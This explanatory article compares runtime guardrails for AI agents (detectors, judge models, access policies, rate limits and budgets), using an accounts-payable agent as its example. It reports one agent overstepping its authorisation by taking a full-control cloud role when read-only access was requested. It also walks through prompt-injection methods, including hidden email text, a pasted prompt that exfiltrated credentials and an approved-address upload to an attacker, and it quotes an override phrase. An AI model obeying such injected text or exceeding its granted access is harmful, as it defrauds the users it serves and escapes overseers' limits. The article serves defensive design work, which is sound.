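# Runtime guardrails, rate limits and budgets for AI agents: what each catches and what it misses

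## How an AI agent's traffic flows and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. Engineers call this software the harness. It builds the model's input, carries out the tool calls in the model's output and returns the results to the model. A tool can be almost any function, such as a mailbox search, a database query, a bank transfer or a shell command. Two streams of messages therefore pass through the harness: model traffic, which is the model's input and output, and tool traffic, which is the calls to tools and their results.

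Both streams can be checked in transit. A runtime guardrail is any check outside the agent's model that can block, change, delay or flag traffic while the agent runs. Chatbots had such checks too, but an agent's errors can do more than produce bad text. For example, an agent can send money to a thief.

### One agent, one task

Suppose an agent handles accounts payable, the work of paying a company's suppliers. It has four tools, which let it read supplier emails, query the ledger, issue payments and run scripts. On Friday a clerk types a request to pay the week's invoices, which starts the loop.

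1. The harness builds the input from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the four tools with the parameters each accepts, and the clerk's request. It sends all of this to the model.
2. The model returns a request for a tool call: read the invoices mailbox from Monday onwards. At this stage nothing has happened to the mailbox. The model has only produced text that names a tool and its arguments.
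3. The harness runs the call and adds the result, eleven emails, to the input.
4. The harness sends the longer input back to the model, which now asks for a ledger query about an invoice from a paper supplier. The ledger shows an order for £4,200, still unpaid, and that result joins the input as well.
5. The model asks for a payment of £4,200 to the account number in the supplier's email. The harness issues it and adds the receipt.
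6. When no invoices remain, the model asks for a script that writes a spreadsheet of the week's payments. It then returns an ordinary message to the clerk with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle for OpenAI's coding agent and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. A check on each call may therefore run hundreds of times in a single task, so even a half-second delay or a 1% error rate can add up.

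The input also accumulates. An email that arrives at step 3 is still there at step 5, when the model picks an account to pay, in the same text as the clerk's request. Codex attaches a role to each message (system, developer, user or assistant) to indicate how much weight the content should have, but these roles don't prevent a sentence in an email from influencing a payment.

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a design in which a developer exposes data or functions through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server as a client.

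### Where a check can sit

The loop offers five places for a guardrail.

| Point | What a check there can read | Example on the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The assembled input | Look for orders to the model in the clerk's request |
| After the model | The model's answer or proposed tool call | Remove bank details from the message to the clerk |
| Before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Refuse a payment to an account that no supplier has registered |
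| On the tool's result | The data that the tool returned | Cut a hidden instruction out of an email before it joins the input |
| In the operating system | A running program's access to files and the network | Stop a script from opening the folder of bank passwords |

A check can only use the information that reaches it. If the bank's payment function sits behind a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, that server receives the amount and the account but not the conversation. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) deliberately keeps the full history with the host, the application that runs the agent, and has the host enforce security policy and consent. The server can therefore compare £4,200 with a ceiling, but it cannot tell that the account number came from a suspicious email. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) still requires servers to validate inputs, control access, rate limit calls and sanitise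 outputs.

Companies with many agents often put their checks in a gateway, a server that traffic passes through on its way to models or tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) made this easier in July with a version that puts the tool's name in a header of each web request. A gateway can now allow, refuse or count calls to a payment tool, for example, without opening the body of the message. Unless the tool's developer has marked the payment amount for copying into a header, it stays in the body, and a gateway that reads only headers can count payments but not add them up.

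A check's timing matters as much as its position. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a guardrail on the user's input runs alongside the model by default, which saves time. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) or run tools by the time the guardrail detects a problem. The accounts-payable agent could already have sent a payment by then. Developers can make the guardrail finish before the model starts, but this delays the response.

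When several agents share a task, the same toolkit applies input guardrails only to the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only to the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. In a finance department, that means checking at the payment tool, even if the clerk's request has already been screened. Anthropic's toolkit also lets developers run their own code before a tool call, when it can block or modify the call, and after the result comes back.

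The harness can also stop before a tool call and ask a person, which is the safest arrangement in theory but depends on that person's attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Much of the interest in automatic guardrails comes from findings like this.

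In Anthropic's guidance for Claude Code, permission settings in the harness decide whether a tool call runs, and isolation enforced by the operating system limits what a command can reach once it is running. The isolation restricts which directories the agent may read or change and which servers it may contact. This is useful for scripts because someone who reads a script before it runs may not be able to work out every file it will open, whereas the operating system handles each attempt as it happens. Some checks don't cover every action. In OpenAI's toolkit, for example, calls to the built-in shell tool skip the tool guardrails.

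### Detectors, access policies and limits

Guardrails also differ in how they work. A detector evaluates content and returns a score or a verdict. Some detectors are guard models, which are language models trained to label content or actions as safe or unsafe. For the accounts-payable agent, a detector might scan each supplier email and flag one that uses white text on a white background to hide an instruction to pay all future invoices to a new account.

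An access policy is a set of explicit rules that determine whether a tool call may run. For example, the finance department might allow payments only to accounts in its supplier register. This rule compares the account number with the register and does not check the email.

Limits restrict how much an agent may do or spend, whatever the content of its actions. A rate limit caps requests, tokens or calls per unit of time, for example twenty payments an hour. A quota caps the number of uses over a longer period or a whole task. A budget caps a cumulative total, such as tokens, money spent or value transferred. The department might set a weekly budget of £50,000 for payments.

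Suppose the email with the white text arrives and the model follows its instructions. The detector may catch the text, and the policy blocks the payment because nobody has registered the new account. The weekly budget would not stop the payment, since £4,200 is well under it. If a fault instead makes the agent query the ledger forty thousand times overnight, the detector and the policy pass every query because each one is harmless and permitted, and only a limit ends the run. A registered supplier who quietly doubles an invoice is harder to catch. The detector has no attack text to find, the policy allows the payment because the account is registered, and the budget only limits how much the company can lose.

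### Attacks and errors

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives instructions and data together in the same text. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two routes in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. In direct injection, the attacker's words enter through the user's input. In indirect injection, they are in a document, web page or tool result that the agent retrieves, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. The indirect route is the obvious concern for an agent that reads email from strangers.

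The direct route only requires a user to paste in an attacker's prompt. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It read like routine setup but included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic found that the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. A clerk who pastes a "supplier onboarding" prompt from a plausible email would expose the accounts-payable agent in the same way.

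A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and one attack can involve both. But a filter that looks for forbidden content won't catch an injection that makes the accounts-payable agent send £4,200 to the wrong account, because paying suppliers is the agent's job.

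An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way. Emails that tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions form one family, whatever their wording or language. Another family uses unusual special characters to imitate the boundary between data and instructions, and another assigns the model a role. The families in use change over time. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use, more than simple commands to override instructions.

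Two error rates describe how well a detector copes:

- The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that a detector passes.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

The false-negative rate is a share of attacks, while the false-positive rate is a share of harmless emails. Suppose the mailbox receives 1,000 emails a day, two of them attacks, and the detector has a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It misses one attack every five days on average and flags about ten harmless emails a day. Roughly ten of every twelve alarms are therefore false, and someone has to read them all or let the agent drop genuine invoices. Making the detector stricter will usually reduce missed attacks but increase false alarms. The attack success rate is a separate measure, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim, because an email can get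 past the detector and still fail to influence the model.

### From chatbot filters to agent guardrails

When chatbots spread in 2022 and 2023, developers screened what users typed for jailbreaks and what models wrote for harmful content. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, and in February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described attacks that reach a model through material it retrieves. OpenAI let developers connect its models to outside functions in 2023, MCP standardised such connections from late 2024, and developers carried the chatbot filters over to agents. Kim and colleagues, who reviewed 128 papers from 2023 to October 2025, judge that these filters remain useful for screening what an agent reads, though attackers who adapt to them often get past. Their review also covers newer checks on tool calls and sequences of actions, as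 well as access control, which ordinary software had used long before. Of six open-source agents they examined, only two, both built to browse the web, had a guardrail on their inputs. By 2026 the large developers' toolkits offered checks around individual tool calls as standard.

### Which check should carry the weight

Few people in this field now expect to stop prompt injection completely. OpenAI has said that some attacks on AI browsers will likely persist (Fortune, 2025). People disagree about what to rely on if prompt injection can't be fully prevented.

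Those who favour detectors point out that no one can write rules in advance for everything an agent might read or be asked to do, and that a detector can stop a poisoned email before the model acts on it. But repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that, on a benchmark of prompt injections, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the defences. Those figures cover all the defences in and around the model, but repeated attempts also make it more likely that an attack will get past a detector, and a fraudster can send a hundred emails for almost nothing.

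Anthropic concludes that such defences cannot stand alone and puts hard boundaries first, because persuading an agent does not change a rule about files or network addresses. These boundaries can still fail. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. A malicious file supplied the attacker's key to that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The boundary did not stop the upload because every connection went to an approved address.

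Limits are meant to cap the company's losses when detectors and policies fail, on the assumption that both will at some point. A budget of £50,000 a week caps what an agent can spend, but the company could still lose that full amount in a week.

Most practitioners would use all three. Kim and colleagues recommend layers but warn that one layer can weaken another, for instance when a filter strips out safety instructions that a later check relies on. Whether the layers are enough depends on how often a single attack gets past all of them. For example, a polite, businesslike email about an invoice from a registered supplier, for a sum below every cap, might get past them all.

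## The case for detectors that screen what agents read and write

Most attacks on an agent arrive as language and can be worded in any way. Kim and colleagues point out that attackers can plant instructions in tool descriptions and an agent's stored memory as well as in emails and web pages. A rule that searches for "ignore your previous instructions" won't catch a supplier's email that redirects payments to a new account, and adding more phrases won't catch the same email in Portuguese. People who build detectors argue that only a system that processes the meaning of the text can recognise such attacks.

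Many actions need to be checked against what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a cloud role with full control of the account. A detector caught the mismatch between the role and the request. A fixed rule banning that role would also stop administrators who need it.

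Developers can also retrain a detector without changing the agent. In late 2025 Anthropic tested its browser agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, against a program that combined known injection techniques. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The model was the same throughout, so the gain came from the safeguards, but the original ones show that a poor detector can add almost nothing. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. A provider that retrains a shared detector on that email could protect all of them at once.

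### How four kinds of detector reach a verdict

Small text classifiers are the simplest detectors. The software splits the supplier's email into tokens, and a small neural network turns them into a list of numbers that represents the whole email. A final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Developers set the weights by training the network on thousands of labelled emails and adjusting it after each error. Such a classifier is fast and needs little compute, but it learns only from those examples.

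Guard models are language models, so they produce their verdicts as text. The best-known family is Meta's Llama Guard, which takes a list of hazard categories followed by the content to check and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) argues that Llama Guard moderates content and does not assess actions. Its verdict on a command that deletes every file depends on the surrounding text, not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible. The supplier's email contains no hate or violence, so a guard model trained only on those categories could easily pass it.

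A general model can do the same job with written instructions and no special training. Engineers call this arrangement a judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that replaces most of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent:

1. Fixed rules let through calls that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and edits inside the project's own folder. Everything else goes to the judge.
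2. The harness assembles a transcript of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations and all tool results.
3. The judge answers with a single token, block or allow, under instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If the answer is block, the judge receives the same transcript again, this time with an instruction to reason first. It compares the call with a list of forbidden actions, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user authorised.
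5. If the second answer is also block, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness turns to a person.

The second step prevents the agent from talking the judge into a bad decision and keeps injected text in tool results away from the judge. It also hides useful evidence. For the accounts-payable agent, such a judge would receive the payment and its account number, but not the email the number came from. Anthropic therefore runs a separate detector on tool results before the agent processes them, which adds a warning to the agent's input when it finds a likely injection.

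Judges are slower than classifiers, so developers use them sparingly. Yang's system, for example, applies rules first and consults a judge only when the rules give no clear answer. If it can't reach the judge, it holds the action for review.

Linear probes use a model's internal state. While a language model processes an email, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as activations. To build a probe, developers run labelled emails through the model, save the activations from one layer and fit a weight to each position in the list, so that the weighted sum comes out high for attacks and low for harmless emails. At runtime the software computes this sum for each token of a new email, takes the average or the maximum, and converts it into a score. This costs almost nothing if the model is processing the email anyway. However, the developer needs access to the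 model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet don't have, and must fit the probe again whenever the model changes. (Anthropic calls its detector for tool results a "prompt injection probe", but it describes the detector's job and not its internals, so the name doesn't settle whether it is a linear probe.)

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's comparison of several detector designs for its customer-facing agents. The fastest method compared each request with stored examples of good and bad ones, but it handled new phrasings poorly and needed new examples for every agent. A fine-tuned classifier did well on the agents in its training data and worse on others. The team chose a judge, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, because it could serve many agents if each came with its own written description of permitted and forbidden requests.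 When an agent gains a new function, its owner edits the description without changing the judge.

### Setting the threshold

Someone has to pick a threshold to turn scores into verdicts, usually by starting from the number of false alarms the operator can tolerate. Suppose the finance department accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. It collects 10,000 harmless emails from its own mailbox and scores them all. The hundredth-highest score, say 0.83, becomes the threshold, because 100 of the 10,000 emails score at least that high. The department then scores a set of known attacks. If 95% of them reach 0.83, the detector's recall, the share of attacks it catches, is 95% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

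A stricter false-alarm target lowers recall. At 0.1%, the threshold rises to the tenth-highest score in the harmless sample, perhaps 0.97, and the detector now misses attacks that scored 0.90. The threshold also becomes less reliable, because it depends on only ten emails and might have been different with another sample. The method works only if the harmless sample resembles real traffic. A threshold set on English invoices may produce many false alarms when a new supplier sends invoices in Polish.

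A judge that answers only yes or no gives no score to sort by, so developers adjust its instructions or swap the model. The two stages of Anthropic's judge differ only in the final instruction. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the cautious first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the full process also let through more dangerous actions than the first stage alone, 17% compared with 6.6% in a set of real cases and 5.7% compared with 1.8% in a synthetic set.

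Uber faced the same choice between models and accepted more missed attacks so that its customers could use the product. The model it deployed approved 99–100% of harmless requests and took a median of 95 milliseconds, but it also approved 15% of a set of generic attacks. The other four models approved 7–12% of those attacks. The smallest of them approved only 49–67% of harmless requests, depending on the sample.

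### When attacks are rare

In the accounts-payable mailbox, where two of 1,000 daily emails were attacks, the detector raised about ten false alarms for every two real ones. The ratio worsens as attacks become rarer. For example, a company's agents might process 100,000 inputs a day, ten of them attacks, with a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs.

- Of the 10 attacks, it catches 9 or 10 on a typical day (9.5 on average).
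- Of the 99,990 harmless inputs, it flags about 1,000.
- The share of alarms that are real is therefore 9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9), or about 0.9%.

More than 99% of alarms are false. Raising recall to 100% would hardly help, since it would add one real alarm every two days. The false-positive rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless input in 10,500.

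Advocates have two answers. One is to pass flagged inputs to a slower, more careful check. If this second stage removed false alarms in the same proportion as Anthropic's does, the 1,000 would shrink to about 47, though perhaps one real catch would be lost too. A small team could handle the remaining alarms, about 15% of which would be real.

The other answer is to make false alarms less disruptive. If a false alarm only adds a warning to the agent's input, or makes the agent try another route, no person has to review it. Anthropic says that a false block in its coding agent usually leads to just one retry. This matters in long tasks because false blocks add up. At a rate of 0.4%, and assuming that errors are independent, an agent that makes 200 checked calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block. The approach suits coding better than payments, where there may be no other way to pay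 a blocked invoice and the supplier goes unpaid.

### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on agents with and without detectors, mainly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared the leading developers' documents and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Much of the evidence therefore comes from Anthropic's tests of its own products.

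The figures below show the share of attack attempts that succeeded, and come from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). "Input detector" means the screen on tool results, and "auto mode" adds the judge on tool calls. All the models reasoned before they answered.

| Test | Guardrail | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.8 (July) | Auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% |
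| Browser, Opus 5 (July) | Auto mode | 3.70% | 0% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 (July) | Input detector | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Coding, Fable 5.1 (September) | Input detector | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 (September) | Input detector | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Sonnet 5 (September) | Input detector | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The browser result for Opus 4.8 is the best evidence for detectors here. Professional attackers wrote injections for 129 simulated websites and tasks, with ten attempts at each. Nearly a third of the attempts worked without safeguards, but only one worked with the detectors running. However, the attackers wrote the injections in advance and did not adapt them to the detectors.

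For the coding tests, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The input detector removed about 78% of the successful attempts against Fable 5.1, whichever version of the attacker Gray Swan used. But it helps much less against a persistent attacker. The stronger version succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios without the detector and in 36 with it. Anthropic says the test deliberately favors the attacker, because real attackers risk discovery with each attempt and can't practise on the exact target.

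The benefit also depends on the model. With Sonnet 5, the detector cut the stronger attacker's successes by only 19%, perhaps because the few attacks that fooled this model were also the hardest to spot. Fable 5.1's result was affected by a different detector, which looks for cybersecurity misuse and hands some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack went through it. When the September tests included such handovers, Opus 5's attack success rate on the original coding test without the input detector was 2.68%, compared with 0.56% in July, so figures from different cards are hard to compare.

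Anthropic also commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the same models without safeguards succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was little for the detectors to prevent. The test's results for OpenAI's coding agent are a better measure. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the agent's automatic review, a cut of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that review.

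A research vendor working for Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live system would probably do better. Still, the gap is so wide that a detector looks preferable to an inattentive reviewer.

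Uber's results suggest that detectors do better when given specifics of the agent's job. Pal and colleagues tested their judge on about 2,000 messages to and from four imaginary agents, including one for banking. With only a general description of each agent, the judge wrongly approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. With a list of each agent's permitted requests, which the team revised once after studying the errors, the figure fell to 4.7%, and false blocks stayed near 3.7%. With only a list of forbidden requests, the judge wrongly approved 49.0%, mainly because it missed harmless requests outside the agent's job. The team labelled the messages from the same lists of permitted requests that it gave the judge, which favours that design. The tests covered only malicious users, not instructions hidden in documents.

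### Four commercial products compared

Companies that don't build their own detectors can buy them. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) compared four products. The researchers work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, which makes DKnownAI Guard, the product that ranked first. They drew 1,018 entries at random from eight public collections of harmful prompts, reviewed each by hand and judged that 852 should be blocked and 166 should not. They then sent every entry to all four products. In the table, the true-negative rate is the share of harmless entries that a product let through, or 100% minus its false-positive rate.

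| Product | Recall (852 harmful entries) | True-negative rate (166 harmless entries) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 96.5% | 90.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% | 89.8% |
| Azure Content Safety | 83.9% | 85.5% |

The top two products stand apart from the others on recall, but the true-negative rates don't reliably distinguish any of the products. DKnownAI Guard let through 150 harmless entries and the Amazon product 149. With only 166 entries, chance could move any of these rates by four or five percentage points.

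The products also ran at different thresholds. Li and colleagues counted any sign of harmful content reported by Microsoft's product as a block, but only high-confidence results from Lakera's. Comparing the products' recall at the same false-positive rate would be fairer.

The winner's false-positive rate was 9.6%, but ordinary supplier emails should set off far fewer alarms, because all 166 harmless entries came from collections of harmful prompts and look suspicious by design. The recall figure is also hard to apply to agents. Many of the harmful entries are requests for hate speech, pornography or violence, and the published results don't separate these from attacks on agents, so a product could score well and still miss a forged change of bank details.

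### What the advocates concede

The developers of these systems are fairly open about their weaknesses. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released the improved browser safeguards, and it describes the 17% miss rate of its March 2026 judge as "the honest number". That figure comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the judge treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by improving the judge's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

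Detectors also need constant maintenance. Pal and colleagues expect any fixed detector to lose its value as attackers and customers change their habits, so Uber keeps revising its specifications using errors from live traffic. In a similar exercise that Anthropic paid for, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the judge, reported what worked and attacked again after the repairs. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on attacks designed to find the judge's weak points. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the repaired judge caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

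Anthropic warns that good results on a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. For example, Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that within weeks of the 0-in-720 result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack succeeded in three of five runs, and each of its steps looked reasonable by itself. Some developers respond by training detectors on whole trajectories or by combining several detectors.

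Few advocates would let a detector decide alone when a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic accepts that its judge is arguably worse for anyone who already checks every action carefully, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

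## The case for access policies on tool calls

An attacker can write text to fool a detector as easily as to fool the agent it protects. A good enough reason can always fool a judge that weighs reasons, as Rehberger's attack on auto mode did. People who favour access policies want security to rest on rules that persuasive text can't override.

### The reference monitor

This argument is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Any user might be hostile and might run any program, so the defence could not depend on programs behaving well. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. It set three requirements:

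- The monitor must resist tampering, since an attacker who can change it can switch off the protection.
- It must check every attempt. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, was insecure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

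In an AI agent, the model is the untrusted program, and its tool calls are the attempts to check. Designers assume that an attacker may control the model completely and ask what the model could still do. A judge model can check every call and sit out of the agent's reach, but it fails the third requirement because nobody can analyse billions of weights or test every possible input. Good test scores can't substitute for that analysis. Anderson noted that when testers fail to break into a system, its security is unknown, and the same could be said of a detector that stops every attack in a test.

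Developers often put their rules in the prompt instead. The accounts-payable agent's instructions might include "never pay more than 5,000 euros". Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, call such an instruction "a request, not a control". They built an agent that tests software for security holes, and describe three ways such an instruction can fail. The model picks its words partly at random, so it will sometimes break a rule by chance. A long task can fill the model's input until earlier material, including the rule, drops out. And text that the agent reads can contain an instruction to ignore the rule.

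If a rule exists only in the prompt and the model proposes a forbidden call in 2% of tasks, the forbidden call runs in 2% of tasks. If a separate program checks each call against the rule before it runs, no forbidden call runs, even if an attacker gets the model to propose one in every task. This holds only for calls that reach the check, and the check blocks only what the rule forbids.

### From tool lists to policy languages

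The simplest access policy is an allowlist, a list of the tools an agent may call. A finance department could leave out the script tool and remove a class of attacks. But an allowlist cannot distinguish a payment of €50 from one of €50,000. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a version that removes chosen tools once the agent has read untrusted content. That could suit an agent that researches on the web and then writes a report, but the accounts-payable agent would lose its payment tool when it opened its first invoice.

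Rules on arguments are more precise because they check the contents of the call, such as the amount or the recipient. Companies can combine them with the permissions they already give their staff. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job, so an agent working for a payments clerk may issue payments but one working for a sales assistant may not. Attribute-based access control uses facts about the person, the resource and the situation, and might allow a payment only if the clerk belongs to the office that received the invoice.

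Engineers write such rules in policy languages so that they can review and test the rules separately from the rest of the software. Two common ones, Cedar and Rego, come from ordinary software. In Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, each rule permits or forbids someone to take an action on a resource. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, and can express more general queries over structured data, such as a copy of the supplier register.

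Other languages are designed for agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces one in which a rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. In the paper's example, the rule is triggered when an agent is about to transfer money, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the model re-examine its plan.

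Progent tackles a harder problem, which is that the right permissions depend on the task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model draft a policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes:

1. The model reads the latest tool result and writes a new policy.
2. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one refused.
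3. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can restrict its messages to that name.
4. If it does, someone has to approve the change. An injected email that persuades the model to add a "send email" permission would get stuck here.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted injections, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. But Shi and colleagues configured that test to approve every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the approval step blocked nothing and the low rate depended on the model writing good rules. The initial policy alone, without later updates, cut the rate to 2.5%.

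### Asking a person

Policies can send only selected calls to a person, who should then see fewer prompts and give each one more attention. *Trident* (2026) tested a system that asks for approval when a call breaks the rules for the current task but not the company's permanent rules. Each approval covers one exact call. On a benchmark of 45 tasks, the system asked about once per attacked run. When the researchers granted every request, 3.4–4.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. When they assumed a user who refuses any request that shows the attacker's call, no attacks succeeded.

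Real users will fall between those figures, possibly closer to the first. Only 5.7–8.8% of the requests in attacked runs showed the attacker's call, and the rest were for legitimate work. Attacks are rarer in everyday use, so almost every request would be legitimate, and users may become as inattentive as they are to Claude Code's permission prompts.

### Tracking where data came from

A rule on arguments can check an account number against a register. It is less useful when no register exists, for instance when an agent may email anyone the user mentions, because an address from the user's request looks the same as one injected through a web page.

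Some systems therefore label each value with its source and apply rules based on the labels. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model turns the user's request into a short program. For the accounts-payable agent, the program might read the invoices, look up each supplier and pay it. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details such as the amount from each email. The software that runs the program records where every value came from, so a rule can accept an account number from the ledger and refuse one from an email. A hidden instruction to pay someone else cannot change the program, because the program is written before the agent opens the email.

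FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, labels data by how much the company trusts it and how confidential it is. The planning model doesn't need to write the whole program in advance, but FIDES hides untrusted values from it.

Both designs struggle when the next step legitimately depends on an email. If a manager asks an agent to "take care of what the caterer asks for", the plan depends on the caterer's email. *Trident* lets a limited amount of this information through. Its planning model never receives the email, but sends questions with a fixed set of answers to a separate model that does. Each answer uses up part of an allowance measured in bits. Finding out whether the email contains an invoice uses one bit, and finding out which of three registered vendors sent it uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the total allowance is *b* bits, counting signals such as a refused call, an attacker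 can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different sequences of visible actions.

The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof by computer. With an allowance of zero bits, the attacker has no influence on those actions. But 20 bits permit about a million sequences, and the median run on their benchmark used 19–26 bits for answers alone. At that level the bound is too loose to be reassuring, and the protection comes mainly from the rules on payments and the user's approval.

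### One rule for payments

Suppose the company also has suppliers in the euro area, and the finance department adopts a rule that each call may pay at most 5,000 euros, and only to a vendor in the ledger against an approved invoice. A program needs a more exact version of this rule to enforce it.

1. The currency is euros, and the amount is above zero and no more than 5,000.
2. The account number matches the one in the ledger for that vendor.
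3. The call names an invoice from the same vendor that the ledger lists as approved and unpaid.
4. The amount equals the amount on that invoice.
5. If any of these facts is missing or the ledger doesn't respond, the payment fails.

The original sentence did not require the payment to match the invoice, so an agent could have used an approved invoice for €80 to justify a payment of €5,000. The check must also read the ledger directly, because the agent's statement that somebody approved an invoice does not prove that anyone did. And the agent must not be able to approve invoices or edit vendors' accounts, or an attacker could have it change the records before making the payment.

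| Proposed payment | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €4,200 to a new account from a hidden instruction in an email | Refused | The account is not the vendor's account in the ledger |
| €3,000 to a registered vendor with no invoice | Refused | Nothing has been approved |
| €900 for an invoice that the agent paid on Monday | Refused | The invoice is no longer unpaid |
| €7,500 for a genuine, approved invoice | Refused | The amount is over the cap, so a clerk has to pay it |
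| €4,900 for work a registered vendor never did, on an invoice that a busy manager approved | Paid | Every condition holds |
| €4,000 to a vendor whose account number a fraudster persuaded a clerk to change last month | Paid | The ledger itself is wrong |

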